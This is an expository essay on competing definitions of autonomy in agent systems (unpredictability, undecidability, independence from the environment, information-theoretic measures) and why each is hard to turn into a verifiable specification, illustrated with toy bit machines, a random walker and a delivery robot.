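# Definitions of autonomy in agent systems and why they are hard to verify

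## Agents, environments and the meaning of verification

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *auto*, self, and *nomos*, law. People have long applied the word to cities and persons, and engineers now also apply it to driverless cars, space probes and household robots, but they do not agree on what it means. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) reviewed uses of the word in artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building artificial ones, and found no common definition. Some roboticists called a robot autonomous if it carried its own power supply and computer. Others required it to devise its own goals, and one school of theoretical biology required it to continually produce itself, which no robot of the time did. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) still reported no universal agreement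 among engineers who verify such machines.

Nobody can show that a machine is autonomous without a definition that determines definitively whether a machine qualifies, and few published definitions do this.

### Agents and environments

An agent is a system that takes input from an environment and acts on it. The environment is everything outside the agent's boundary, including people and other agents. One example, from *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), is a self-driving car. The car controls its own speed and steering, and pedestrians, other vehicles and the weather are part of its environment.

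The stock example of a very small agent is the thermostat. Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a textbook chapter, describes it as a sensor with two possible readings, "too cold" and "temperature OK", and a rule that turns the heating on for one and off for the other. A state is a description of a system at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs, so the thermostat's environment has two states. Turning the heating on usually moves the room from one to the other, though not if somebody has left the door open. Wooldridge therefore models an environment as a function env(s, a), which gives, for each state s and action a, the whole set of states that could come next. The agent is a function too: it takes the sequence of states so far and returns an action. (The thermostat needs only the latest state.) Put the two together and they generate runs, each of the form

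s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

where every action is the one that the agent's function returns and every state is one that the environment allows. A run is one complete history of the agent in its environment. Wooldridge counts two agents as behaviourally equivalent if they have exactly the same runs in every environment, whatever the machinery inside them. That is convenient for an engineer who cares only about results, and inconvenient for anyone who thinks that autonomy depends on how a machine arrives at its actions.

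A goal is a property of the agent's behaviour that the agent must achieve or maintain. For the self-driving car, reaching the destination is a goal to achieve, and keeping a safe distance from the car in front is a goal to maintain throughout the trip.

All of this assumes a known boundary between agent and environment. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, warn that it is probably impossible to talk consistently about individuals without a rigorous definition of the environment, and they propose to find the boundary from measurements instead of assuming it. Engineers mostly choose the boundary themselves. Even then, whether a machine counts as autonomous can depend on its surroundings. Leahy and colleagues call a robot on an assembly line automated and not autonomous, because the factory controls its conditions so strictly that engineers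 can predict every decision it makes. By this reasoning, the same robot might count as autonomous if it were mounted on a truck and sent to clear rubble.

### Specifications and how to check them

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough that a given behaviour either meets it or does not. "The reactor never explodes" is a specification for a nuclear reactor's controller. In Wooldridge's terms, the property must hold in every run that the controller and the reactor can produce together. "The controller acts reasonably" is too vague to be a specification. Leahy and colleagues regard the gap between such statements and specifications as one of the hard problems of the field, because people easily recognise reasonable conduct but find it very difficult to write down as requirements.

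Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, and there are three main ways to do it. Engineers can prove mathematically that the system's design meets the specification. They can use model checking, which automatically searches all the states that a model of the system can reach and either finds a violation or establishes that there is none. Or they can test the system, which examines only some of its possible runs, in the world or in a simulator. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of some thirty researchers, note that nearly every technique needs a specification first, and that many specifications are conditional, so that the system guarantees certain properties if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Proof and model checking usually apply to a simplified model of the system, so a proof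 or check that finds no fault can still mislead if the model omits something important.

The meaning of a verification result also depends on whether the specification describes the world or the agent's beliefs about it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) discusses robots controlled by a BDI agent. Engineers write such a program's decisions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions that they can inspect. A model checker for these programs can prove that the agent will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". It checks the same code that the robot will run, which removes one source of error. But the property concerns a belief, and beliefs can be wrong. As Wooldridge points out, an agent's database may record that a valve is open when it is shut, because a sensor is faulty or the information is old. A robot could likewise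 satisfy this specification without having reached the goal location.

### Thermostats and payroll programs

In the 1990s "agent" became a fashionable word for software, and people asked how agents differed from ordinary programs. Franklin and Graesser, in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, collected about ten published definitions and tested several of them against a payroll program, which hardly anyone would call autonomous. Three of the definitions, together with Franklin and Graesser's own, show how much they differ. The three come from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Pattie Maes's *Artificial life meets entertainment*, and a survey of agent theories by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings.

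| Definition | What it requires | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors | Agent | Agent, if input counts as sensing and output as acting |
| Maes, in *Artificial life meets entertainment* | Inhabits a complex, dynamic environment, senses and acts there autonomously, and so realises the goals its designers gave it | Depends on whether a room is complex enough | Unclear |
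| Wooldridge and Jennings | Operates without direct intervention and controls its own actions; communicates with other agents; responds in time to changes; takes the initiative | Not an agent, having no language to communicate in | Unclear, if it has a graphical interface and a primitive language |
| Franklin and Graesser | Belongs to an environment that it keeps sensing and acting on; its actions serve "its own agenda" and influence what it will sense later | Autonomous agent | Not an agent |

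Russell and Norvig's definition covers almost everything, and the table of definitions in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) includes a nearly identical sentence from the 2020 edition of their textbook. The definitions by Maes and by Wooldridge and Jennings are stricter, but both include "autonomous" or "autonomy" as a condition. Wooldridge and Jennings explain autonomy as operating without direct intervention and having "some kind of control" over actions and internal state. A thermostat meets that condition, and is excluded from their full definition in the table only because it cannot converse.

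Franklin and Graesser do better on the payroll program. They exclude it because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once "and then goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again. Neither reason is very strong. A payroll program that keeps year-to-date totals reads its own earlier output every month, and an administrator can easily leave it running in the background all year. Since Franklin and Graesser accept an agenda built in by a designer, the program would then be an autonomous agent, although it calculates pay exactly as before. They also accept that their definition admits thermostats and bacteria, acknowledging that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes."

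Nowostawski and Purvis (2007), in *The Concept of Autonomy in Distributed Computation and Multi-agent Systems*, explain what a thermostat lacks by comparing it with a bacterium. The heater that the thermostat controls almost entirely determines the room's temperature, while a bacterium has to cope with surroundings that it cannot control or predict. Russell and Norvig avoid the question by treating the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly describes a system as an agent with goals and beliefs only where doing so brings some benefit. This approach is sensible for analysis but less helpful for verification, because if autonomy too is only a useful way of looking at a machine, two people with different uses in mind can disagree about whether the same machine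 is autonomous and both be right.

Franklin and Graesser's definition depends mostly on the phrase "its own agenda", which rules out little, as one of their own cases shows. They imagine an agent whose single drive is to do whatever George tells it, and they conclude, with some discomfort, that it acts autonomously, since obeying George is its agenda. Thirty years of work on agents have not settled this case, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) leads to the opposite conclusion. It treats an agent as autonomous when nobody retains authority over its behaviour, wherever its goals came from, so George's agent is not autonomous as long as George can countermand an order.

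### Two standing objections

Two arguments come up again and again when people propose a definition of autonomy.

The random-walker objection uses the example of a machine that moves one step left or right at each moment, depending on the toss of a fair coin. This machine is plainly not autonomous, so any definition it satisfies must be wrong.

According to the regress objection, an agent must make every choice by some standard, and a choice is fully the agent's own only if the agent also chose that standard. But choosing that standard requires another one, and so on without end.

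### Six small machines

Thermostats and payroll programs carry everyday associations, so it helps to try the definitions on simpler machines. Four such machines each hold a single bit. At every step, the environment supplies each machine with a new bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of all earlier bits. The machines differ only in the rule for their next bit. The last column shows what happens when each machine starts at 0 and the environment supplies 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

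| Machine | Rule for the next bit | The machine's next five bits |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Random, by a fair toss inside the machine | 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 (one possibility among 32) |
| Copier | The environment's current bit | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Clock | The opposite of the machine's last bit | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Mixer | The exclusive-or of the machine's bit and the environment's bit | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 |

Exclusive-or is an operation on two bits that gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. When both inputs are fair random bits, neither alone carries any information about the result, but together they determine it. *Towards Definition of Higher Order Causality in Complex Systems* (2024) uses this property as its standard example. Someone who knows only the mixer's present bit, or only the environment's, can do no better than guess the mixer's next bit.

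An observer who sees only the machines' own bits will soon identify the clock but cannot tell the other three apart, because each produces fair, independent bits. An observer who also sees the environment's bits will soon identify the copier and the mixer, though the coin will match either rule for n steps in a row with probability 1 in 2ⁿ.

The coin also shows how much depends on where we draw the boundary between system and environment. Its random source is inside the machine. If we redraw the boundary to put the source outside, the coin becomes a copier of a second environmental bit, even though its wiring is unchanged. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of autonomy and tried it on simple automata. They ran into a similar problem and ended up questioning the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" from which they had started.

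The fifth machine is a random walker on a ring of eight cells, numbered clockwise from 0 to 7. It contains the coin, and moves one cell clockwise when the coin's bit is 1 and one cell anticlockwise when the bit is 0.

The last machine is closer to what companies build. It is a delivery robot that carries parcels around an office building and stores a list of goals, such as taking a parcel to the third floor, collecting the outgoing post and recharging before the battery runs down. Its program picks the next goal and plans a route, and the staff can add goals to the list.

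### Two tasks for a verifier

"Verifying an autonomous system" can mean showing that the system is autonomous, or showing that a system people already call autonomous behaves as it should. A system can pass either test and fail the other. If a clerk steers a delivery robot by remote control and every parcel arrives on time, the robot meets its delivery specification, but hardly anybody would call it autonomous. People would call a robot that set its own goals autonomous, even if it failed its specification by blocking a fire exit.

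Checking an agent's behaviour does not require deciding whether the agent is autonomous. If the random walker starts at cell 0, it stands on an even-numbered cell after any even number of moves. A model checker can establish that this holds in every run by searching at most sixteen combinations of cell and odd or even move count, even though nobody can predict any of the walker's moves. The claim that the walker eventually visits cell 4 holds with probability 1, but it fails in the run where the coin alternates forever and the walker moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1. The specification therefore has to state whether the claim must hold in every run or only with probability 1.

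Most engineering work concerns behaviour. Farrell and colleagues describe LENS, a framework that grades a system on eight capabilities, including autonomy and dependability, which it grades separately. Even practical advice has been slow to appear. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) report in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the IEEE's guide to the subject is nearing completion after six years as a draft.

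To show that a system is autonomous, a verifier must first turn a definition of autonomy into a specification, which is hard to do with the definitions in the table. When Franklin and Graesser presented theirs at a workshop, a panellist, Charles Pettrie, pressed them for an operational version. They responded that one has to describe the agent's environment, senses, actions and drives, and the mechanism that selects its actions. The drives are the difficult part because they appear explicitly in the code of only some programs, and in others an observer has to infer them from how the parts affect one another. A thermostat has a drive to keep the room at 20 degrees only in the sense that its wiring tends to do so, and inspecting the wiring cannot show whether that agenda is the thermostat's own or belongs to whoever set the dial.

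## Autonomy as unpredictability

By one definition, a machine is autonomous when an observer cannot predict what it will do. Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991), in *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, expect ordinary people to give this answer when asked why a dog seems autonomous and a chess computer does not. The UK's Ministry of Defence once made a similar distinction for weapons. According to Airforce Technology, the ministry held that an automated system follows rules, so people can always predict its outcome, while an autonomous one must understand "higher-level intent and direction". Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the ministry has since withdrawn the doctrine containing this definition.

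The best argument for the proposal is that if an observer can compute everything a machine does from its inputs, then the inputs seem to control the machine, and so does anyone who can set them. The copier is the clearest example, since whoever supplies its next bit determines what it does. Schroeder (2020), in *Autonomy and the Perspectives of Its Artificial Implementation*, finds the same idea in the philosophical tradition, which required an autonomous being to start causal chains without being caused to do so. In the early nineteenth century, Laplace imagined a demon that could calculate the whole future from the position and momentum of every particle, which seemed to leave no room for anyone's decisions. Schroeder thinks the traditional standard conflicts with science, because a classical physical system depends on its own earlier states even when nothing outside acts on it.

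### Indeterminacy in software agents

Nowostawski and Purvis apply the idea to software. If a process is entirely deterministic and predictable "from a given observer's point of view", they say it has no autonomy, because it is a function of its environment. If the observer cannot fully predict it, they speak of autonomy and choice.

Their comparison of the thermostat with the bacterium supports this. They concede that nobody can predict exactly when a thermostat will switch, but events in its room can unfold in only a few ways, while events around a bacterium can unfold in many more.

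The difference they describe lies mostly in the surroundings. The thermostat's switching would become hard to predict in a hall where visitors keep opening the doors, and the bacterium's behaviour would become easier to predict in a laboratory dish at a constant temperature. Neither move would change how far, if at all, the thermostat or the bacterium governs itself.

Nowostawski and Purvis also give a formal definition, which depends on who can write an agent's inputs. Agent A is not autonomous with respect to agent B if B can write to every data source that A reads in a given context. If no single agent can do this, A is relatively autonomous, and if no group of agents can do it together, A is absolutely autonomous. This is much easier to check than most definitions, because an engineer can list the sources and see who has access to them. But it still gives odd results. If the copier is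 connected to a Geiger counter that no agent can influence, it becomes absolutely autonomous, although it only repeats what it receives.

They acknowledge that absolute autonomy makes no sense as a property of a program, but recommend that designers assume it of other people's programs. In their platform, KEA, an agent requests a service from another agent only when it needs one. The other agent may refuse, so the first must have an alternative ready. This is good engineering advice, but it applies equally to any unreliable device, such as a printer that often jams.

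### The random-walker objection

The random walker is as unpredictable as a machine with two options can be. It is equally likely to move clockwise or anticlockwise at each step, so even an observer who knows everything about its past and its wiring will guess wrong half the time. If unpredictability made a machine autonomous, the walker would be an ideal example of an autonomous machine.

Yet the walker has no aim, since no cell on its ring is better for it than another. It also makes no decision, because it moves wherever the coin sends it without comparing the two directions. The environment determines the copier's moves and a coin determines the walker's, and it is hard to see why the second should count as self-government when the first does not.

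Published versions of this objection use other examples. Covrigaru and Lindsay write that "indeterminacy and unpredictability will not suffice as criteria of autonomy", and they deny that a machine would become autonomous by generating its own goals at random. Wandschneider (1998), in *Autonomy in Determinism*, argues that quantum indeterminacy cannot explain autonomy. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, one condition of agency is that a non-random process inside the agent generates its will, which excludes the walker. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who contrasts the creative unpredictability of intelligence with the "noisy unpredictability of a random number generator".

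If the delivery robot sometimes tossed a coin to decide whether to abandon its route, it would become harder to predict and worse at delivering parcels, and I doubt that any engineer would call it more autonomous. This is a problem even for the view that unpredictability is only one ingredient of autonomy, because an ingredient has to contribute something. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018), for instance, combines a predictable chooser with a switch that sometimes replaces its choice with a random one.

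### Predictable because competent

Conversely, some good candidates for autonomy are easy to predict. Covrigaru and Lindsay start from what they call the standard scientific view, that dogs and computers alike obey deterministic laws. They set quantum effects aside as irrelevant to things of that size. They add that chaotic systems obey such laws and are still unpredictable, so failing to predict something is no evidence that it is undetermined. Whatever distinguishes the dog from the chess computer must therefore be something a deterministic system can have. They propose the ability to select among several independent goals, since the chess computer has only one.

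The delivery robot has several goals and selects among them. When its battery runs low and the charger is forty metres away, anyone who knows the robot can predict that it will go and recharge, because it has an aim and is good at pursuing it. A robot that sometimes ran out of power in the corridor would be less predictable and less able to keep itself running.

Yampolskiy discusses a more complicated case, the chess computer Deep Blue. Its developers did not know which move it would make at each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. Yudkowsky describes this as a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Perhaps, then, a machine is autonomous when people can predict the results of its moves but not the moves themselves.

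The walker is a counterexample to this version too. Its moves are random, yet it will eventually reach cell 4 with probability 1. Nowostawski and Purvis give another example, in which agents numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to some limit, move about and meet at random. When an agent meets another whose number is a multiple of its own, the one with the larger number destroys itself. Nobody can predict the order of the meetings, but in the end only the agents with prime numbers are left. Neither the walker nor these agents are trying to achieve anything.

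Yampolskiy also offers a short proof that people cannot predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system more intelligent than any person. Anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition. The proof does not account for an easy way to predict a machine without matching its intelligence, which is to run a second copy on the same inputs. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic chess program can predict its every move by giving the copy the same position and settings, even though the program's own programmers cannot predict those moves without running it.

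### Unpredictable to whom?

Entropy makes this dependence on the observer exact. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. *An Information-Theoretic Primer* explains entropy as the amount of "freedom of choice", or the degree of randomness. Engineers can use the two descriptions interchangeably without any harm, but a definition of autonomy has to tell them apart.

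Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains when an observer already knows something relevant. The table gives the conditional entropy of each machine's next bit for two observers. Both know the machine's rule and all its bits so far, and one also sees the environment's current bit before the machine responds. The last two rows add a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called a seed.

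| Machine | Bits of uncertainty per step, environment hidden | Bits of uncertainty per step, environment visible |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 1 |
| Copier | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 |
| Mixer | 1 | 0 |
| Pseudo-random generator, seed unknown | 1 in practice | 1 in practice |
| Pseudo-random generator, seed known | 0 | 0 |

The mixer's unpredictability on a given step depends on what the observer can see. An observer who sees the environment's bit can predict the mixer's next bit with certainty, while one who cannot see it can only guess.

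The argument about control does not account for the clock, which is perfectly predictable but is not controlled by its inputs, because it ignores them. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) even treats this kind of predictability as a sign of autonomy, proposing a measure that rises when a system's own past helps to predict its future.

The figures also depend on how often the environment supplies each input. If it starts to supply 1 nine times out of ten, the uncertainty of an observer who cannot see the environment falls from 1 bit to 0.47 for both the copier and the mixer, although neither machine has changed. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, points out that measures calculated from observed behaviour depend on the task environment and on how well the observer has sampled it, so they are "not intrinsic properties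 of the agent itself".

For the pseudo-random generator, unpredictability also depends on the observer's computing power. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An observer with unlimited computing power could try them all, and after seeing a few hundred bits of output would almost certainly find that only one seed fitted, leaving no uncertainty about the rest. An observer who could test a trillion seeds a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all, so the output of a well-designed generator would be effectively random to them. If that observer then learned the seed, the output would become completely predictable. By the unpredictability definition, the generator would lose its autonomy even though nothing about the generator itself had changed.

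Nowostawski and Purvis include the observer in their account, and Covrigaru and Lindsay believe that autonomy itself is "in the eye of the beholder". A property can depend on an observer and still be useful, as visibility is. But unpredictability depends on facts that have no bearing on whether the machine governs itself, such as where a slip of paper is. It is also awkward to verify, because a verifier who fails to predict a machine may have found real indeterminacy or may merely lack the seed.

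### Undecidability instead of randomness

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) defines unpredictability in a way that avoids both problems. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm can answer every question in the class correctly in finite time, and undecidable if no algorithm can. The best-known undecidable class is the halting problem, which consists of questions about whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Azadi argues that, for every truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable.

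This is a promising reply to the random-walker objection. Undecidability does not come from missing information, so finding the seed does not remove it. Requiring undecidability also excludes the walker on its ring of eight cells, since a short search can determine which cells it can reach, however random its moves are.

Azadi defines autonomy by three conditions, which deliberately do not mention undecidability:

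1. The agent has internal states that it can maintain and update, and its immediate inputs do not wholly determine them.
2. Part of the rule for its next step comes from its own internal logic, so that outside stimuli do not completely fix its actions.
3. It can read from its environment and write to it.

The first theorem is that any agent that meets these conditions and aims to achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation that a universal Turing machine can. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. It has a control unit with finitely many states and an endless tape on which the unit reads and writes symbols. Azadi proves the theorem by building such a machine out of the agent. The first condition allows Azadi to assign a different internal state of the agent to each state of the control unit. The second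 allows the agent's internal logic to serve as the control unit's rules, which determine what it writes, which state it enters and which way it moves. The third allows the environment to serve as the tape. Finally, Azadi gives the agent the goal of reaching the state that corresponds to the machine's accepting state.

The second theorem is that an autonomous agent has at least one property that no algorithm can predict. The environment can hold any program and any input as the starting contents of the tape. The agent will then eventually enter a state that corresponds to halting exactly when that program halts on that input. An algorithm that could predict, for every starting state, whether the agent will ever halt in this sense would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can.

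The mixer is a good test of the three conditions, but it needs an environment to write to. Here that environment is a single lamp, which is on (1) or off (0). At each step, the mixer's new bit is the exclusive-or of its old bit and the lamp's, and the lamp takes on the mixer's old bit. The mixer has an internal state that its input does not wholly determine. The same input can lead it to different bits, depending on that state. It also reads the lamp and writes to it. The mixer therefore meets all three conditions, unless we rely on Azadi's remark that the second condition makes the agent a source of "novel behaviors". The definition does not explain what would count as novel.

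Together the mixer and the lamp have only four states. If both start at 0, they stay there. From any other start they cycle through three states: mixer 0 and lamp 1, then mixer 1 and lamp 0, then both 1. Following three steps is therefore enough to show that they will never both be 0 if the lamp starts on. Whether they will ever reach a state with some other property is equally easy to check. Azadi's own first lemma includes the general result that an algorithm can always work out which states a finite automaton can reach. So the mixer satisfies the definition even though nothing about its future is undecidable.

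The proof fails because it assumes more than the conditions state. An agent with internal states need not have enough of them to represent a universal machine's control unit, and the mixer has only two. An agent's internal logic also need not include the particular rules that a universal machine needs, and a lamp cannot serve as the machine's endless tape.

Two further premises fill these gaps. The first theorem assumes an agent with arbitrary goals, and one possible goal is to finish wherever a universal machine would finish, so the theorem comes close to assuming Turing-completeness. The proof of the second theorem assumes a "suitable environment", which must be unbounded and usable by the agent as a tape. The undecidability comes from these premises, not from the three conditions. Without the tape, the control unit of a universal Turing machine is only a finite automaton, and its future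 is as decidable as the mixer's.

Azadi lists the assumption of unbounded resources as a limitation of the framework, and it is a serious one for anyone applying the theorem to real machines. The delivery robot has a finite memory and works in a finite building. If we describe both digitally, the number of joint states is enormous but finite, so every question about which states they can reach is decidable in principle, even if no computer could finish the search. If autonomy implied undecidability, no robot with finite memory in a finite environment could be autonomous.

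Undecidability also doesn't make a machine unpredictable in the ordinary sense. Someone who knows a universal Turing machine's rules and the contents of its tape can work out its next million steps by following the rules. By the measure in the table above, its entropy is 0 bits per step, the same as the clock's. The undecidable questions concern an unlimited future, and they are undecidable only as a class. For one machine with one starting state, the answer is either yes or no, so a program that prints the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which answer is right. Azadi's third theorem, which links undecidability to the impossibility of computational shortcuts, relies on individual starting states for which the question is undecidable, and no such states exist.

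Undecidability is also common in systems that nobody would call autonomous. Azadi mentions Rule 110, an endless row of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so many questions about its behaviour are undecidable. Azadi argues only that autonomy implies undecidability, not the reverse, so Rule 110 doesn't contradict the theorem. But undecidability cannot provide the "principled distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous systems" that Azadi also wants from it, because non-autonomous systems can be undecidable too.

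Azadi draws the distinction on other grounds. Later in the same paper, Azadi denies that any AI system can be autonomous, however complex it is, although a computer with expandable storage would meet the three conditions and come as close to Turing-completeness as a physical object can. The companion paper *Naturalizing Free Will* bases autonomy on biological organisation and on real physical indeterminacy, which a living system harnesses to maintain itself. A random walker moves entirely by chance, so if organisms are autonomous and the walker is not, the difference must be that organisms harness indeterminacy to maintain themselves.

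## Autonomy as independence from the environment

The copier does not govern itself, because the environment's bit determines the copier's next bit. Under one definition, a system is autonomous to the extent that its environment does not determine what it does.

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent is always autonomous *from* something. An agent is autonomous from stimuli when its own architecture mediates between input and response. It still reacts to events, but its reaction also depends on what it believes and wants. Castelfranchi calls this "cognitive reactivity" and uses it to address the "Descartes problem" of the external causes of behaviour.

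When the delivery robot comes to a closed door, it waits if its parcel is for the room behind the door and drives past if the parcel is for another floor. Someone who controls only the doors can therefore influence the robot's actions but not dictate them.

Even a simple device can act partly on its own internal state. Many thermostats turn the heating on below 19 degrees, turn it off above 21, and leave it unchanged in between. At 20 degrees, whether such a thermostat is heating depends on its own previous state. Castelfranchi presumably refers to beliefs and goals to exclude such devices, but then we need to know which machines have beliefs and goals.

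In a definition that sounds similar, Russell and Norvig's textbook calls an agent autonomous to the extent that its behaviour rests on its own experience and not on knowledge that its designer built in. A delivery robot that learns when the lifts are busy is more autonomous than one with a timetable in its code. But experience comes in through the sensors, so by this definition the robot becomes more autonomous as the environment does more to shape its behaviour, which is the opposite of independence from the environment. We can reconcile the two ideas a little by separating present inputs from past ones, since a robot that has learned a lot depends less on what it senses now, though more on everything it has sensed before.

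### The random walker returns

A random walker chooses each step with an internal coin flip, and nothing in its environment changes the odds. If independence from the environment were enough for autonomy, the walker would be perfectly autonomous, and a delivery robot would be less autonomous because it stops for closed doors.

Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) answer this objection in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, the journal version of the working paper by Ay and colleagues. As Albantakis explains, they require both that external factors not control the system and that the system determine itself. The coin meets only the first requirement, because its present bit does not affect its next one.

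Their measures use mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. If an observer already knows a third variable Z, the corresponding quantity is

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Let S be the system's present state, E the environment's present state and S′ the system's next state. Three quantities matter here:

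- The plain measure, I(S′;S), is how much the system's present state tells an observer about its next state.
- The conditional measure, I(S′;S|E), is how much the system's present state adds for an observer who already knows the environment's state. It is above zero only if the response to the same stimulus depends on the system's own state, so it is a fair numerical version of Castelfranchi's idea.
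- The inflow, I(S′;E|S), is how much the environment's state adds for an observer who already knows the system's state.

An identity links them. Together, the system and the environment provide this much information about the next state:

I(S′;S,E) = H(S′) − H(S′|S,E).

Subtracting H(S′|S) and adding it back splits the total into two parts:

I(S′;S,E) = [H(S′) − H(S′|S)] + [H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,E)] = I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S).

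Doing the same with H(S′|E) splits it differently:

I(S′;S,E) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

Both sums equal the same total, so

I(S′;S) + I(S′;E|S) = I(S′;E) + I(S′;S|E).

Krakauer and colleagues interpret the two sides as two ways of assigning credit. On the left side, the system gets credit for everything that could have been predicted from its own state, and the environment gets the rest, while on the right side the environment gets credit first. The probabilities alone are not enough to determine which assignment is right.

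### The four machines

The table gives the results in bits. The environment's bits are fair and independent, as before, and the observer looks at a random moment in a long run, so each machine's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. (An observer who knew where the clock was in its cycle would have no uncertainty to reduce, and the clock would score 0 throughout.)

| Machine | Plain measure, I(S′;S) | Conditional measure, I(S′;S∣E) | Inflow, I(S′;E∣S) |
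|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Nothing the observer knows reduces the uncertainty about the coin's next bit, so every difference is 0. The environment's bit alone determines the copier's next bit, the clock's own bit determines its next bit, and the mixer's next bit depends on both its own bit and the environment's.

The coin scores 0 on both measures of autonomy, so the extra requirement seems to answer the random-walker objection. The clock, however, scores 1 bit, the maximum for a one-bit machine, and nothing flows into it from outside. This is a strange ideal of autonomy, because the clock cannot respond to anything, whereas the delivery robot has to stop when a child runs into the corridor.

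The mixer scores 0 on one measure of autonomy and 1 on the other. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases complementary or synergistic, because the next state can be predicted only from the system and the environment together. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend the conditional measure only where there is no such synergy, and acknowledge that with synergy, neither the system nor the environment alone can be credited with the result. Synergistic cases are very common. For example, the delivery robot's action at a closed door depends on the door and the robot's errand together, much as the mixer's next bit depends on two bits.

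### Who controls whom?

Bertschinger and colleagues use the conditional measure when the system cannot influence its environment, and the plain measure when the system fully controls its environment. They find it unclear whether the system or the environment produced the correlations when each influences the other.

Two machines with a lamp show why. One is the clock, wired to a lamp that always shows the clock's previous bit. The other is the copier, which copies a lamp that alternates by itself. If both machines start at 0 and both lamps start at 1, the two set-ups produce exactly the same run:

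| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each measure has the same value for the copier and the clock, because their runs are identical. The plain measure is 1 bit, because the machine's next bit can be predicted from its present one. The conditional measure is 0, because the machine's next bit can already be predicted from the lamp. The plain measure therefore gives the maximum score to a copier that only follows its lamp, and the conditional measure gives a score of zero to a clock that controls its lamp. To choose the right measure, we must already know whether the machine or the lamp is in control, which is most of what we wanted to find out.

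Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version, which resolves this ambiguity when we know how the parts act on one another. In this version, the experimenter sets the states instead of observing which ones occur. Suppose we set each machine's bit by a fair coin and leave the lamp alone. The clock's next bit will be the opposite of the one we set, which gives 1 bit of information. The copier's next bit will match the lamp regardless of the bit we set, which gives 0. Both results are now correct, but getting them required intervening on the machines, or at least knowing how they are wired.

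Albantakis concludes more broadly from such cases that if autonomy depends on a system's mechanisms, two systems can behave in the same way and still differ widely in autonomy. Watching a machine work would then not be enough to certify it as autonomous.

### Remembering the environment

In a research report for the Max Planck Society, Bertschinger (2009) describes a close relationship between measured autonomy and memory. An experiment by Albantakis shows how this relationship can arise and why it is a problem.

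Albantakis used simulated evolution to produce small artificial agents that had to follow a path. Each agent had at most four hidden units between its sensors and its motors, and symbols along the path signalled left and right turns. In the easiest version, the symbols always had the same meanings. In two harder versions, the meanings changed at random between trials, so it helped an agent to work out which symbol meant left and remember it. Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each version and analysed the 97 final agents that completed every path.

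The conditional measure, calculated with the agent's last four sensor readings in place of the environment, was close to 0 bits for agents in the easiest version of the task and about 1 bit for the others. It hardly varied among agents with the same task, even though their wiring differed greatly. The causal measure varied considerably. In the task with two changing symbols, the extra bit was probably the agent's memory of which symbol meant left.

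Russell and Norvig would count this bit towards the agent's autonomy, because the agent learned it from experience. But the bit came from the environment, only a little earlier. Albantakis points out that the figure might fall to zero if the calculation included more past sensor readings. Albantakis still thinks memory should count towards autonomy, since it frees an agent from its immediate surroundings. If we discount everything the agent has taken from its environment, the measure may capture only random noise in the agent's own parts.

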